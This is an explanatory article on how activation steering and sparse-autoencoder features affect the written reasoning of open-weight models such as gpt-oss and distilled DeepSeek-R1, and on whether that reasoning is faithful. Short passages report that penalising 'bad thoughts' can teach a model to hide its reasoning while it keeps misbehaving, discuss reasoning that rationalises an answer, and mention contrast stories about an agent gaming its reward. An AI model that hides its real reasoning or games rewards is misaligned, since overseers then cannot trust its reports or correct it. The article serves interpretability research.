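# How changing internal features alters the written reasoning of open-weight models

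## What written reasoning, internal features and steering are

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a sum, such a model first writes some lines of working, then the result. Researchers call these lines written reasoning, or chain of thought. They look like an account of how the model reached its answer, though researchers disagree about whether they are one. One way to find out is to change some of the numbers the model computes while it is writing and observe the effect on the reasoning and the answer. This requires access to the model's parameters (its weights), so most of this work uses open-weight models, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines as models whose trained weights anyone can download and run.

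A model asked "What is 17 × 6?" might write, "17 × 6 is 102. Wait, let me check. 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and together that is 102," and then answer 102. If it would have given the same answer without the check, then the check made no difference to the answer. There may also have been nothing like doubt inside the model, even though the text reads as if the model doubted its answer and resolved the doubt by checking.

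### How a transformer writes one token at a time

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the whole text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. The model produces both its written reasoning and its final answer this way.

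Within a single run, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers: 24 of them in the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and 36 in the larger, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes the result at each token separately. The layer then adds what it has computed to the list it received:

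list after the layer = list before the layer + what the layer computed

This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) partly uses GPT-2-XL, an older model in which each activation consists of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the latest token into probabilities for the next one. So when the model in the example has written "102." and is about to write "Wait", the final activation must contain a pattern of numbers that makes "Wait" likely.

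One run can do only so much computation, because a hard question does not get more layers than an easy one. Writing down intermediate results is a way round the limit. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board each time. Such a person could still solve a long problem by leaving partial results on the board. The board would not have to show every calculation, though, and the person could write in a private code. For the model, the board is the text. As long as nobody interferes with the network, the tokens are all that passes from one run to the next. (In practice the software keeps some earlier results in a cache to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens.)

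### How models came to reason at length

At first, people got models to write out their working by including an instruction such as "let's think step by step" or worked examples in the prompt. Developers later trained models to do this without being asked, largely through reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a grader scores each final answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely. The best-known open-weight model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes its training as large-scale reinforcement learning combined with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example texts).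 OpenAI likewise trained the gpt-oss models with fine-tuning and then a long stage of reinforcement learning. These models write their reasoning in a separate part of the output called the analysis channel.

When training grades only the final answer, the written reasoning can take any form that helps the model get that answer right, as Levy and colleagues point out. OpenAI deliberately avoided direct supervision of gpt-oss's reasoning, on the view that reading a model's reasoning helps detect misbehaviour only if it hasn't been trained to look well behaved. But the reasoning wasn't trained to be an accurate report either. The check in the example could be a by-product of training on answers. If attempts that contain a line like "Wait, let me check" succeed more often on hard problems, training may make the line more likely everywhere, including after sums where it changes nothing.

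Smaller models can acquire the habit through distillation, in which developers train them to reproduce reasoning written by a large model. DeepSeek made distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, starting from existing Qwen and Llama models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A distilled model learns to write "Wait, let me check" by imitation, so the phrase may not serve the same function in the small model as it did in the large one.

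### Open-weight models in late 2026

The main Chinese families of open-weight models are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models. The main American ones are Meta's Llama and Muse, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and Amazon joined them on December 1, 2026, when it released the weights of Ergo. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, a level that Anthropic's proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the proprietary frontier. Qwen stands out for the number of models that developers have built on it, which is more than 170,000 according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report from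 the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

Researchers who study internal states often work with smaller and older models than these leaders because they have to run the same model many times. The smaller gpt-oss model fits in 16 GB of memory. Lambert's list of open-weight models used in research contains only Llama and Qwen releases, apart from one 2022 model.

An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. A researcher can read and change every activation in such a model but usually cannot look up which training texts led it to write "Wait".

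### Directions and steering

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 1,600 numbers. Steering relies on the idea that some directions represent concepts or behaviours, and that the further an activation lies along one of these directions, the more strongly that concept or behaviour figures in the network's computation. Researchers call a property represented this way an internal feature. One direction might correspond to affection, another to weddings, and another to rechecking earlier steps. Turner and colleagues point to older examples of the same idea. Arithmetic on word vectors could capture analogies, and researchers shifted activations in image generators along a direction that corresponded to smiles.

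If a direction does stand for a concept, adding more of it should bring the concept out in the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + α·v

where v is the direction and α, the strength, sets how much of it to add. A negative α subtracts it. The layers that follow then compute with h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it. The weights stay as they were, and so does the prompt. If v stands for checking one's work, a positive α ought to make "Wait, let me check" more likely after "102.", and a negative α ought to send the model straight to its answer.

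When a model is told to check its work, the instruction is in the prompt and the model can refer to it, whereas a direction added by steering appears in the text only through its effects. The researcher knows about this unstated influence and can look at whether the written reasoning reflects it.

Steering took its present form in 2023. Earlier work, such as that of Subramani and colleagues in 2022, had run a separate optimization to find each steering vector. Turner and colleagues replaced the optimization with subtraction, which is one of several ways to obtain a steering vector. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of that difference while the model continued some other text, so that a sentence beginning "I hate you because" might continue warmly. They called this activation addition. In December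 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, extended the method by averaging the difference over hundreds of pairs, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to any single pair, and adding the result at every token after the user's prompt. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues applied steering to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, using vectors for behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty.

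### Faithful reasoning, and three questions about it

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation and the influences that produced the answer. In a common wording from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), an interpretation is faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that gives models this definition and tells them to avoid stating something that wasn't part of the real process or leaving out something that causally affected the answer.

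*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. The steps must be causally relevant, so a step fails if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, which rules out arguments unrelated to the real reason for it. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. It must also be sound by the standards of logic or of its field. Soundness fits awkwardly with the other conditions, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. The paper concedes that soundness is not a strict requirement, although it also calls the four conditions jointly necessary. An account can leave out the billions of multiplications that go into producing "102" and still be faithful, provided it names the causes that mattered and gets their relations right.

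People who argue about faithfulness often treat three questions as one: whether the written reasoning is useful to the model, whether it caused the answer, and whether it shows a reader why the model gave that answer.

Written reasoning is useful if the model gets more answers right when it writes out its working. This is measured on average, so a habit of checking may raise accuracy over a thousand problems without helping on 17 × 6. Text can also be useful without explaining anything. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each new term depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to produce 42, but the list does not show how the program gets from there to 42. The program could even add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten when it reads the number back. The written numbers would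 then be wrong, but the result would still be right. Similarly, "Wait, let me check" might play a part in the model's later computation that has little to do with what the words mean in English.

To find out whether the text caused the answer, researchers have to change the text. If a researcher cuts the reasoning off after "17 × 6 is 102" and the model still answers 102, it did not need the check. If the researcher instead keeps the check but changes its last words to "together that is 112", and the model then answers 112, the check can determine the answer even though the model could have done without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these tests by whether they show that the model needs the reasoning or is constrained by it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, with a possible shortcut from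 the prompt straight to the answer. The path need not run through every sentence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness generally judge a model or a response as a whole and overlook what individual steps do. In the example, the opening sentence may have fixed the answer while everything after it contributed nothing.

Written reasoning can be correct and still mislead the reader about why the model gave its answer. Suppose the user had added "I think it's 102" to the question and the model had taken the number from there. Every line of the multiplication would still be true, but it would be a rationalization, an argument for an answer that something else had already determined.

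The opposite mismatch can also happen. The network may work out 60 + 42 internally, arrive at 102, and only then write down the same sum. The text then describes the computation correctly but did not cause the answer. It would seem to count as faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's wording, but not under the conditions of Barez and colleagues, because the answer did not depend on it. A reader can still learn from the text how the model multiplies, but the text is less reliable for catching bad decisions. A model that can reach its answer without the text may write something quite different next time.

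## How the reasoning is marked off from the answer and what it contains

To test whether written reasoning affects an answer, a researcher first has to know where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Reasoning models mark this boundary in their output. The markers differ between model families, and OpenAI calls the system in its gpt-oss models harmony.

### One gpt-oss response, token by token

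Harmony divides a conversation into messages. Each message has a header, which gives its author and often a channel, followed by the text. Different special tokens mark the start of the message, the start of the channel name, the start of the text and the end of the message.

OpenAI (2025) published an example prompt with its harmony software. The prompt begins with a system message that contains some dates, the line "Reasoning: high" and a list of the valid channels (analysis, commentary and final). A developer message follows, with instructions and descriptions of the functions the model can call, and then the user's question. The prompt ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

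OpenAI's guide to the format gives one complete response, to the question "What is 2 + 2?", as a list of 36 token numbers. They decode as follows:

| Tokens | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | channel marker, the word "analysis", marker that opens the text |
| 4–21 | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. |
| 22 | marker that ends the message |
| 23–27 | start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "final", marker that opens the text |
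| 28–35 | 2 + 2 = 4. |
| 36 | marker that ends the whole response |

The reasoning takes up 18 tokens and the answer eight. The reasoning just restates the question and describes it as easy. The number 4 appears only in the answer, so the network must have done the addition without writing out any steps.

The commentary channel is mainly for calling functions. A user in a discussion on OpenAI's Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-120b posted the model's output for a question about the weather in Tokyo. The system message had told the model to announce its plans before using a tool. On the analysis channel, the model wrote that it needed the weather function and had to explain its plan first. It then wrote a sentence for the user on the commentary channel and a second commentary message to the function, which gave Tokyo as the location and ended with a special token to trigger the call. The software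 then runs the function, adds the result to the text as a message from the tool, and lets the model continue. The model can go back to the analysis channel, make another call or answer.

gpt-oss usually calls its built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, on the analysis channel. Its reasoning may therefore have search results or program output in the middle, which the model did not write but which can change its answer.

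Reasoning normally stays in the conversation for only one turn. In *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, the Chinese version of its guide to handling raw reasoning, OpenAI asks developers to delete all analysis messages once a final message has followed them. Function calls on the commentary channel can stay. If a tool call is still waiting for its result, the analysis since the last final message also stays so that the model can continue from it. If a user asks in the next turn why the model gave its answer, the model therefore has to explain it without being able to read its earlier reasoning.

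### Think tags

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 use a simpler scheme, in which the model's message contains an opening think tag, the reasoning, a closing think tag and then the answer. *ChatML vs Harmony*, a community post on Hugging Face, shows the same exchange in Qwen3's format and in harmony. Harmony puts the reasoning and the answer in separate messages with their own headers, while Qwen3 keeps them in one message. Qwen3's format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, but GLM 5.3 Flash keeps it by default, according to the documentation of Cerebras, a company that hosts open-weight models.

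Think tags make it easy to turn reasoning on and off, because software can write the first tag for the model. According to Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026), DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models, starts the response with the opening tag when thinking is on. When thinking is off, it starts with the closing tag, and the model continues as if the reasoning were already over. With gpt-oss, the usual software leaves the model to write the first channel name itself, but a researcher can supply one. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) added the final channel's header to the prompt while fine-tuning gpt-oss, so that the model answered with no analysis first.

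Formatting details like these can distort an experiment. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that kept their earlier reasoning with agents that lost it, and had to decide whether to leave an empty pair of think tags where the deleted reasoning had been. In a control with an 8-billion-parameter model, the formatting alone moved the median cost ratio from 1.43 to 7.31. Software that converts tokens back into text can also drop the special tokens that separate the reasoning from the answer. Cerebras warns that its "raw" setting returns gpt-oss's reasoning and answer joined with nothing in between. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model whose developers made its thinking markers ordinary tokens so that the markers survive the conversion and other programs can find the reasoning.

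### Labels on a single stream

Channels and tags label parts of a single stream of tokens. The same weights produce the reasoning, the markers and the answer, and a separate program uses the markers to split the text and send each part where it belongs. Ronacher says the model puts its reasoning in the analysis channel by "a learned convention". Ronacher also reports that some older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their thoughts into command-line instructions that discarded the text.

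Models can also break the convention by putting the answer in the reasoning part. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open-weight models to reason in Greek and measured how often this happened. On English questions, the rate was 0.5% for the original gpt-oss-20b and 15.6% for the original Qwen model. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b's rate was 10.3% on Greek questions. The two gpt-oss figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions were in different languages, but any leakage shows that the software doesn't enforce the boundary.

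The network processes the list of channels in the system message like any other text. One user reported on OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-20b that deleting the word "commentary" from the list, in prompts that offered no tools, raised the model's score on a set of simple Python tasks from 1.8% to 36.6%.

When gpt-oss writes the first token of its answer, its attention steps can draw on both the user's question and the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the layers alternate between attention over a window of 128 tokens and attention over the whole text. After a long stretch of reasoning, half of the layers can therefore draw directly on only its last few sentences.

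This design does not force the answer to follow from the reasoning. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, which can be close to zero. Training on answers encourages the model to use its reasoning where that helps, but the format would allow it to write 102 in the analysis channel and 112 in the final one.

### Low, medium and high reasoning

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to support three reasoning levels, which the user selects with a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low". The models learned to associate the line with shorter or longer reasoning, but it doesn't set a token budget. For DeepSeek's models, DwarfStar's maximum setting similarly adds a paragraph telling the model to be thorough and to test its logic against difficult cases.

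Raising the reasoning level improves scores on hard mathematics considerably. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without tools. The smaller model went from 37.1% at low to 91.7% at high, and wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. Scores rise less on tests that depend more on knowledge. On MMLU, a set of college-level exam questions, gpt-oss-120b went from 85.9% to 90.0%. On a set of difficult health conversations, the smaller model did slightly worse at high (10.8%) than at medium (12.9%). OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, which means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the length of the reasoning by the same factor.

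More reasoning clearly helps the model on competition mathematics, but the scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning. The line "Reasoning: high" is part of the prompt, so it can affect the network's computation in ways other than making the text longer.

OpenAI's three levels do not include an off setting. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos set the effort for gpt-oss-20b to "none", the model still opened an analysis channel in all 1,000 cases. Their models with think tags produced no unrequested reasoning in 9,751 responses. The difference fits the way the two formats work, since a program can close a think tag before the model starts, whereas gpt-oss gets only an unfamiliar word in its prompt. The researchers' software separated reasoning from answer only when they had asked for reasoning, so it treated gpt-oss-20b's unrequested reasoning and its answer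 as one text and failed to find an answer in 95 of the logic problems.

A model can leave its think block empty and still write out its reasoning in the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studied models with a switch for turning thinking off, and looked for any visible text before the answer, inside or outside the tags. Of 600 outputs sampled for human review, 402 contained such text. Comparing a model "with reasoning" to the same model "without" may therefore mean comparing more written reasoning to less.

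### Training pressure and hallucinated content

OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning because it had found in earlier research that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning could teach it to hide those thoughts while it went on misbehaving. The model card cites this research in a section on hallucinated chains of thought.

In the same section, OpenAI warns that because the reasoning is unrestricted, it can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not meet OpenAI's usual safety policies. It advises developers not to show the reasoning to users without filtering or summarizing it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% incorrectly without web access. The card's hallucination figures cover only answers, not how often the reasoning contains false statements, and a model's analysis may include a made-up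 fact that its answer leaves out.

### Six kinds of step

Most systematic descriptions of what reasoning contains start from DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. Venhoff and colleagues read 100 pieces of R1's reasoning alongside 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning like this. They identified six kinds of step. The table defines each one and gives an example sentence from invented reasoning about whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n.

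| Kind of step | What the model does | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | restates the task and gives first thoughts | "Okay, so I need to find out whether n² + n + 41 is always prime." |
| Added knowledge | brings in facts from outside the problem | "Euler noticed that this formula produces a lot of primes." |
| Example testing | tries out cases to check an idea | "For n = 1 it gives 43, and for n = 2 it gives 47, both prime." |
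| Uncertainty | expresses confidence or doubt | "I'm not sure a few small cases are enough, though." |
| Backtracking | drops the current approach for another | "Wait, instead of trying more small numbers, let me look for an n that makes it factor." |
| Deduction | draws a conclusion from the current approach | "With n = 40 it is 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41, so the answer is no." |

R1's reasoning tends to open with a stock phrase similar to the one in the first row, which matters for the timing of steering. The categories overlap. The last sentence of the specimen is a deduction but also tests an example, so two careful readers could label it differently. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences and acknowledge that their list of categories may be incomplete.

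They then compared five distilled R1 models with five ordinary models from the Qwen and Llama families on 100 tasks, which included logic puzzles, probability questions and open-ended problems. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and the ordinary ones 14.4. Backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made up a larger share of the distilled models' sentences, while adding knowledge made up a smaller share. Initialization and deduction had similar shares in both groups. So the behaviors that distinguish reasoning models resemble doubt and revision, and they are also the obvious targets for steering.

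The gap in length would probably be wider on harder problems. Venhoff and colleagues cut responses off at 1,000 tokens in their steering experiments, and if they did so here too, the longest responses are incomplete. Length also varies among reasoning models. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's tests, the median reasoning on the same 5,156 Greek questions was 396 tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 1,788 for the Qwen model. Categories based on R1's discursive style may fit gpt-oss's terse notes less well. For example, "Provide answer" in the response about 2 + 2 doesn't clearly belong to any of the six categories.

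### Paragraph breaks and the word "Wait"

Having a language model label every sentence is slow. A simple text search is faster and can cover thousands of responses. It can treat a blank line as the boundary between two steps, and words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" as signs of doubt or a change of course.

Paragraph breaks and marker words such as "Wait" are only rough signs of the steps in a model's reasoning. One paragraph may contain an example, a doubt and a new plan, and a single calculation may run over several paragraphs. If a model writes "Wait, let me check" and then repeats the same multiplication with the same result, it hasn't backtracked in Venhoff and colleagues' sense, because its approach hasn't changed. A model can also abandon an approach by writing "Let me use algebra", which a search for "Wait" would miss. An English word list also doesn't work for a model that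 reasons in Greek.

Longer reasoning usually contains more instances of "Wait", so the raw count partly measures length. Venhoff and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting shares of sentences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were stricter and discarded or redefined any measure of behaviour whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more, which affected three of their original seven.

They also tested whether the outward signs of reasoning predict anything useful. To choose texts for training, they gave each piece of reasoning a score,

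S = 0.40b + 0.25v + 0.25p + 0.10ℓ

where b stands for markers of backtracking, v for signs of verification, p for the share of flowing prose as opposed to numbered lists, and ℓ for length. Human-written explanations of a set of commonsense questions scored 0.27. Reasoning that a language model generated for the same questions scored 0.68. But when the researchers trained one model on the 15,607 highest-scoring pieces and another on the same number chosen at random, the first reached 69.5% and the second 69.0%. Changing nothing but the random seed of a training run could move the result by 7.7 points. Text that looked more like reasoning was no better to learn from, as far as they could measure.

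Repetition that a reader would skip can also help a model reach its answers. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos penalized repetition during generation, one original model lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while the version they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek lost 9.7.

The network computes a high probability for a marker word such as "Wait" before the word appears in the text. Venhoff and colleagues therefore include the token just before each labelled passage when they look for the internal counterpart of a behaviour. For backtracking, that token may be the full stop at the end of a sentence that shows no sign of doubt.

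## Finding an internal direction that corresponds to a way of reasoning

To steer a model towards or away from writing lines like "Wait, let me check", a researcher needs an internal direction that corresponds to checking. There are four main ways to find one.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Passages that show a behaviour, and others for comparison | Average the activations of each group and subtract | One direction for the chosen behaviour |
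| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of unlabelled text | Train a small network to rebuild activations from a few features, then search the features | Thousands of directions without names |
| Gradient descent | Problems with checkable answers | Adjust a vector until steering with it raises the score | One direction that raises the score, with no stated meaning |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation and two trained language models | Turn the activation into text, edit the text, turn both versions back into activations and subtract | One direction for the edit |

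### The difference of means

The first method needs a set of passages D₊ that show the behaviour and a comparison set D₋. The direction is

u = (mean activation over D₊) − (mean activation over D₋)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Just before three checks, a model's activations are (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 2), with a mean of (5, 2). At three other points they are (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), with a mean of (2, 1). The direction u is the difference between the means, (3, 1). Adding u with strength 1 to an activation of (2, 2) gives (5, 3), and subtracting it gives (−1, 1).

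Venhoff and colleagues had no matched pairs of reasoning with and without a behaviour, so they used their full dataset as D₋, including the passages that showed the behaviour. In the example, the mean of all six activations is (3.5, 1.5), so u becomes (1.5, 0.5), half as long but pointing the same way. The change in length does not matter because they then rescaled every vector to the length of the mean activation.

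The subtraction picks up every difference between the two groups. If a model mostly checks sums and rarely checks definitions, its "checking" direction will contain some arithmetic. Matched examples reduce this problem. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write pairs of stories that shared a setup but differed in one respect, such as whether an agent pursues its goal or only games the reward. The paper covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, at a cost of about 48 cents each.

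A vector can work as a detector with far fewer stories than it takes to determine its direction precisely. Vectors built from eight stories on each side already separated unseen stories well, but two vectors for the same concept, built from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). With 128 stories, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors built from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories had a similarity of 0.99.

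### Choosing the layer with attribution patching

In a model with 32 layers, a researcher can compute a direction and add it at any of the 32. The direct way to compare the layers is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in the output. Testing four directions at every layer takes 128 runs for one position in one text.

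Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate. Let L be some number computed from the output, such as the score that the network gives to "Wait" as the next token. The gradient of L lists how fast L changes with each number in the activation a. The estimated effect of adding u is

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

If the gradient of the score at some layer is (0.4, −0.1), adding (3, 1) to that layer's activations should raise the score by about 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. A single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the gradients for all layers. The whole procedure in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

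Venhoff and colleagues computed a candidate vector at every layer and averaged the size of its estimated effect over 500 pieces of reasoning. They chose the layer with the highest average, but passed over early layers with high values because activations there still largely represent the particular word at that position. A direction from such a layer might represent only the word "Wait". For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours they studied. For the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, they chose layer 29 for three behaviours, including backtracking, and layer 24 for adding knowledge.

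The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate measured at the starting point, so it can miss an effect that appears only after a larger push. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important parts of a network. They therefore recommend it as a first filter before real activation patching. Venhoff and colleagues then steered at the layers they had chosen, which tests whether those layers work, but the filter could have missed a better one.

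### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A difference of means requires the researcher to name the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions that can rebuild a model's activations economically, and the naming comes afterwards. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f, in which ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is one feature's direction, and the matching number in f is that feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of f, so that only a few features are active at a time.

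Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a billion tokens of text, half of it chat and half reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The autoencoder turned activations of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which about 85 were active at once, and recovered 84.2% of the variation in the activations. Researchers studying gpt-oss-20b can use existing sparse autoencoders that Andy Arditi released in September 2025. These have about 131,000 features for the residual stream and are hosted on Neuronpedia (2025), a website for browsing features.

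Galichin and colleagues then had to find the features that had something to do with reasoning. They compared how often each word appeared in R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems, discarded words that are common in books, and settled on ten. Words like "maybe", "but" and "wait" were what they had in mind. They gave every feature a score:

score = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

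A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly a feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all. The researchers kept the 200 features with the highest scores, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

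Researchers amplified a feature by adding its direction at twice the highest activation they had seen for it. In one example, the model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Amplifying the feature lengthened its reasoning from about 1,500 tokens to about 2,000, and the reasoning ended with a list of everything the model had checked, including the quadrant, but the answer stayed the same.

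They screened the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. Most of the later tests used those nine best features. The table shows three individual features, with accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average length of the reasoning. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

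| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12,400 tokens | 93.2%, 3,900 tokens | 50.0%, 7,900 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14,100 tokens | 94.0%, 4,700 tokens | 51.0%, 9,000 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7%, 12,000 tokens | 95.0%, 3,600 tokens | 53.0%, 7,500 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11,100 tokens | 93.0%, 3,400 tokens | 46.5%, 6,700 tokens |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain reasoning features lengthens the reasoning and is associated with better results. Feature 16778 fits this pattern, but feature 61104, which had the largest gain on AIME, slightly shortened the reasoning on all three tests. Its AIME 2024 gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the model only went from 16 to 20 correct answers out of 30. The MATH-500 gains are partly due to selection, because the researchers had chosen the features using that same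 test. The comparison also has no control direction, so some of the changes might result from any disturbance of that size.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the features exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original Llama model with ordinary text and found none of the 46 features. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. When they trained the autoencoder further on R1's reasoning, still with activations from the original model, 4% of the features appeared. When they used both the distilled model and the reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which they changed first. The features therefore seem to belong to the distilled model, though a feature that had only rotated during training would also count as absent.

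### Do the features represent reasoning or its vocabulary?

A feature that is active around "wait" and "maybe" could represent doubt or the words people use to express it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by inserting the words into text that contained no reasoning.

Researchers studied 22 combinations of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. For each combination, they recorded every feature's highest activation on 1,000 pieces of reasoning and 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and took the 100 features with the largest difference between the two as candidates. They then found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most, inserted a few of these into the ordinary text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase, and measured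 how much the feature's activation rose.

Ma and colleagues measured responses using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, including those with small effects (a d of 0.2 or more). In the 14 configurations of the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect (0.8 or more). In the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, one of those tested, 77% of the candidates responded with one collection of reasoning text and 59% with the other.

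The candidates that did not respond went through a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received examples of text that activated a feature and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote counterexamples, which were either text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, or paraphrases of real reasoning that should leave it inactive. It had up to ten rounds to produce counterexamples that worked. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

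Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour words. The penalty in training shrinks every feature's value by a fixed amount and sets small values to zero. Suppose the activations during reasoning have one part of size 1 for the word "wait" and another part, also of size 1, for everything else about the reasoning. The second part is spread over 100 directions because no two arguments are alike, so its typical value in each direction is 0.1. If the penalty removes 0.2 from each value, the value for the word falls to 0.8, while nearly all the others become zero. Only about 1% of the second part's squared size remains. Ma and colleagues offer this idealized model, which leaves out most of what happens in training, as motivation for the tests.

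The results refute the common inference that a feature must represent reasoning if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text. They do not rule out that some features respond to both a word and something about the reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features. Ma and colleagues also did not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had chosen by hand, because they drew up their own list of candidates.

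A feature that responds to the inserted word in the insertion test may still represent more than that word. When a network reads "wait" in the middle of a web page, the word may set off some of the same processing that goes with real doubt, and a feature for that processing would then respond too. The paraphrase test partly guards against this. But no feature passed, so the study has no known reasoning feature with which to show that the tests would recognize one.

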